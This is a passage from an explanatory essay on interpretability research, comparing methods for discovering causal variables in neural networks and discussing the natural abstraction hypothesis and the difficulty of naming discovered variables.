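The first row is good evidence that one factor tracks whether the number is even, but this is the easy half of the task because it depends only on the last digit. Saulus and colleagues could interpret the other results only qualitatively. The weak match with divisibility by 3 might mean that the method missed a variable, or that the networks use another strategy, perhaps one that works only up to a million. Nobody knows which variables these networks use. The irrelevant property also matched about as well as the sum of the digits. Saulus and colleagues report an average of 0.72 for the relevant properties,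 which is hard to reconcile with the last column, where the three highest scores average 0.58.

The theorem about exact factors does not directly apply to the three learned factors, because they leave out most of the connections. Every unit in one layer of these networks feeds every unit in the next, so the exact wiring needs only two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, and we would learn nothing about divisibility from them. The scores are also correlations, like those of a probe. Saulus and colleagues leave testing whether changing a factor changes the network's answer in the expected way to future work.

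### What other methods need in advance

The idea of discovering causal variables is older than its use on language models. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, start from a problem in neuroscience. Experimenters show people pictures of faces, or parts of faces, because they suspect that certain neurons respond to them. If they are wrong, the experiment may not reveal what the neurons do respond to. Causal feature learning instead uses a broad range of pictures and sorts them by their effects. Two pictures i1 and i2 belong to the same class if

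P(j | man(i1)) = P(j | man(i2)) for every response j,

where man(i) means that the experimenter shows picture i. The method sorts the responses too, according to how likely each picture makes them.

Chalupka and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar made half of them fire in a single pulse 80 percent of the time, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a steady rhythm 80 percent of the time. The other half fell into a rhythm at random, whatever the picture. From 10,000 pictures, the method recovered the four kinds of picture (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four kinds of response. It did not split the classes by the random rhythm, as grouping responses by similarity would have done.

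Nobody has to name a concept in advance, but someone has to decide which measurements are causes and which are effects. The method also finds only variables that group the causes or the effects, so it misses any variables in between. If we gave it the inputs of the equality circuit as causes and C as the effect, it would sort the sixteen inputs into "yes" and "no" but would not find the intermediate variables B1 and B2.

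An earlier version, *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), required the researcher to name the behaviour to explain. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) likewise builds its high-level model around a known variable of interest, using experiments that shift the low-level variables. This approach suits someone who knows which outcome matters but not what causes it.

Sparse autoencoders need even less, only recorded activations and a choice of how many features to learn and how few should be active at once. But they return features with no functions relating them, so they provide candidate variables and not an algorithm. They are also trained to reconstruct the hidden state, not to preserve its effects. A feature can therefore merge states that have different effects, which is the problem Xia and Bareinboim address.

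*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) keeps the interchange interventions but drops much of the algorithm. Because IIA compares only outputs, the method needs just a list of the answers that the variable's values would produce and a rule for which answer should follow a swap.

In one example, the model has to choose the colour of coconuts from four options labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the right answer, so the list is those labels in order. If the right answer to the source question is in fourth position, the model should answer "A" after the swap. The researcher doesn't need to supply the right answer to either question, because the method reads the position from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. In effect, the researcher specifies how the variable determines the answer, and the model supplies the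 rest of the algorithm.

For the answer position in Llama-3.1 on science questions, this method reached an IIA of 92 percent at the best layer, compared with 84 percent for distributed alignment search (DAS). With equal data and training, the two methods did about equally well. Sparse autoencoder features mostly score below DAS on the MIB benchmark, but for the carry digit in Gemma-2 they reached 44 percent at the best layer, compared with 35 percent for DAS. Even there, the procedure that selected which features to swap relied on the proposed algorithm.

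Using the model's own answers as labels helps when one wants to know what the model takes to be true rather than what is true. Muratore and Mathis chose science questions that Gemma-2 answers wrongly as source inputs. After the swap, the model gave the answer corresponding to its own mistake in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent when the subspace had been trained on the correct answers. Like asking the model directly, this method assumes that the model answers honestly.

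However, the researcher still has to think of the variable. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65, and only someone who knows how carrying works could write it.

| Method | What people supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graphs | Number of factors, recordings with some neurons fixed | Variables and the functions between them |
| Causal feature learning | Which measurements are causes and which are effects, experiments | Classes of causes and of effects |
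| Targeted reduction | A variable of interest, experiments | A simplified model of what influences it |
| Sparse autoencoders | Number of features and how few are active, activations | Features without functions between them |
| Answer lists and swap rules | A variable, in the form of the answers it leads to | The subspace that carries the variable |

### Would people recognise the variables?

Nothing in the factor method favours human concepts, so whether its variables match ours depends on how networks come to divide up the world. The most optimistic view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out in 2021. It combines three claims:

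- For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is only a small part of a full description of it.
- These short summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.
- A wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity. But someone across the room can learn little that matters about the gas beyond its temperature, pressure and volume. On Wentworth's view, any system that learns to predict gases will therefore find something like temperature useful, whether or not it learns from people.

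Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise. Let X and Y be two observations, and let Λ be a variable that explains what they have in common. Λ is a natural latent if X and Y are independent once we know Λ, and we can work out Λ from either X or Y alone. For example, if X and Y are two long series of flips of the same biased coin, the coin's bias approximately meets both conditions.

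Suppose another learner explains the same observations with a different variable, Γ, and we know only that X and Y are independent given Γ. Then Γ must determine Λ. Given Γ, anything we compute from X is independent of anything we compute from Y. We can compute Λ from either one, so given Γ, Λ is independent of itself and must be constant. If Γ is also a natural latent, Λ determines Γ too, and the two learners have the same concept under different names.

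In the four-neuron example, Z is a natural latent of X3 and X4. It determines both, and we can recover it from either, as X3/2 or as 5 − X4. This is one reason to expect different discovery methods to agree on Z, but it doesn't imply that people have a concept for Z.

The way children learn words is some evidence for the hypothesis. A child can learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples, although countless other categories would fit those examples equally well. This suggests that the category stands out to the child before anyone names it. Studies of neural networks also provide some evidence. Huh et al. argued in 2024 that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

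But language models learn from human text, so they could pick up human concepts even if other learners would not. A network trained only on proteins would be a better test. Networks also use quantities that people don't. For example, some units in Llama respond to every fifth or every tenth sum, although the sum they produce is an ordinary concept.

In practice, the variables a discovery method finds also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, but from different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features. This may be a fault of sparse autoencoders more than of the hypothesis.

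The theorem shows that natural latents agree where they exist, but it does not show that one exists for every concept people care about. Temperature can be measured in many ways because it affects every part of a gas, whereas successful deception leaves few traces from which to infer it. The hypothesis may therefore hold better for physical quantities than for the concepts used in safety claims.

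### Naming what the search found

A search returns a variable as a column of numbers, so even if people could understand the variable, somebody has to work out what the numbers represent. Saulus and colleagues did this by comparing the factors with properties they had listed themselves. They therefore still needed human proposals at the end, although recognising a variable is easier than inventing a whole algorithm. A factor that matches nothing on the list remains unidentified, and in a protein-folding network such factors might be the most interesting ones.

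A name can also be too broad. Muratore and Mathis learned a subspace for the position of the right answer from questions whose options were labeled with capital letters. Every swap worked when both questions had lowercase labels instead, but fewer than half worked when the base question had digit labels, even though Gemma-2 answered 95 percent of such questions correctly. The model must therefore also rely on something outside the subspace when the labels are digits, and "the position of the right answer" describes the subspace's role only for some kinds of question.

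Engineers could use an unnamed factor for some purposes, such as checking whether it takes values it never took during testing, or whether changing it has a predictable effect on the output. But to use it to support a claim about deception, they must first show that it concerns deception, which takes the same human judgement as it does for a proposed variable.
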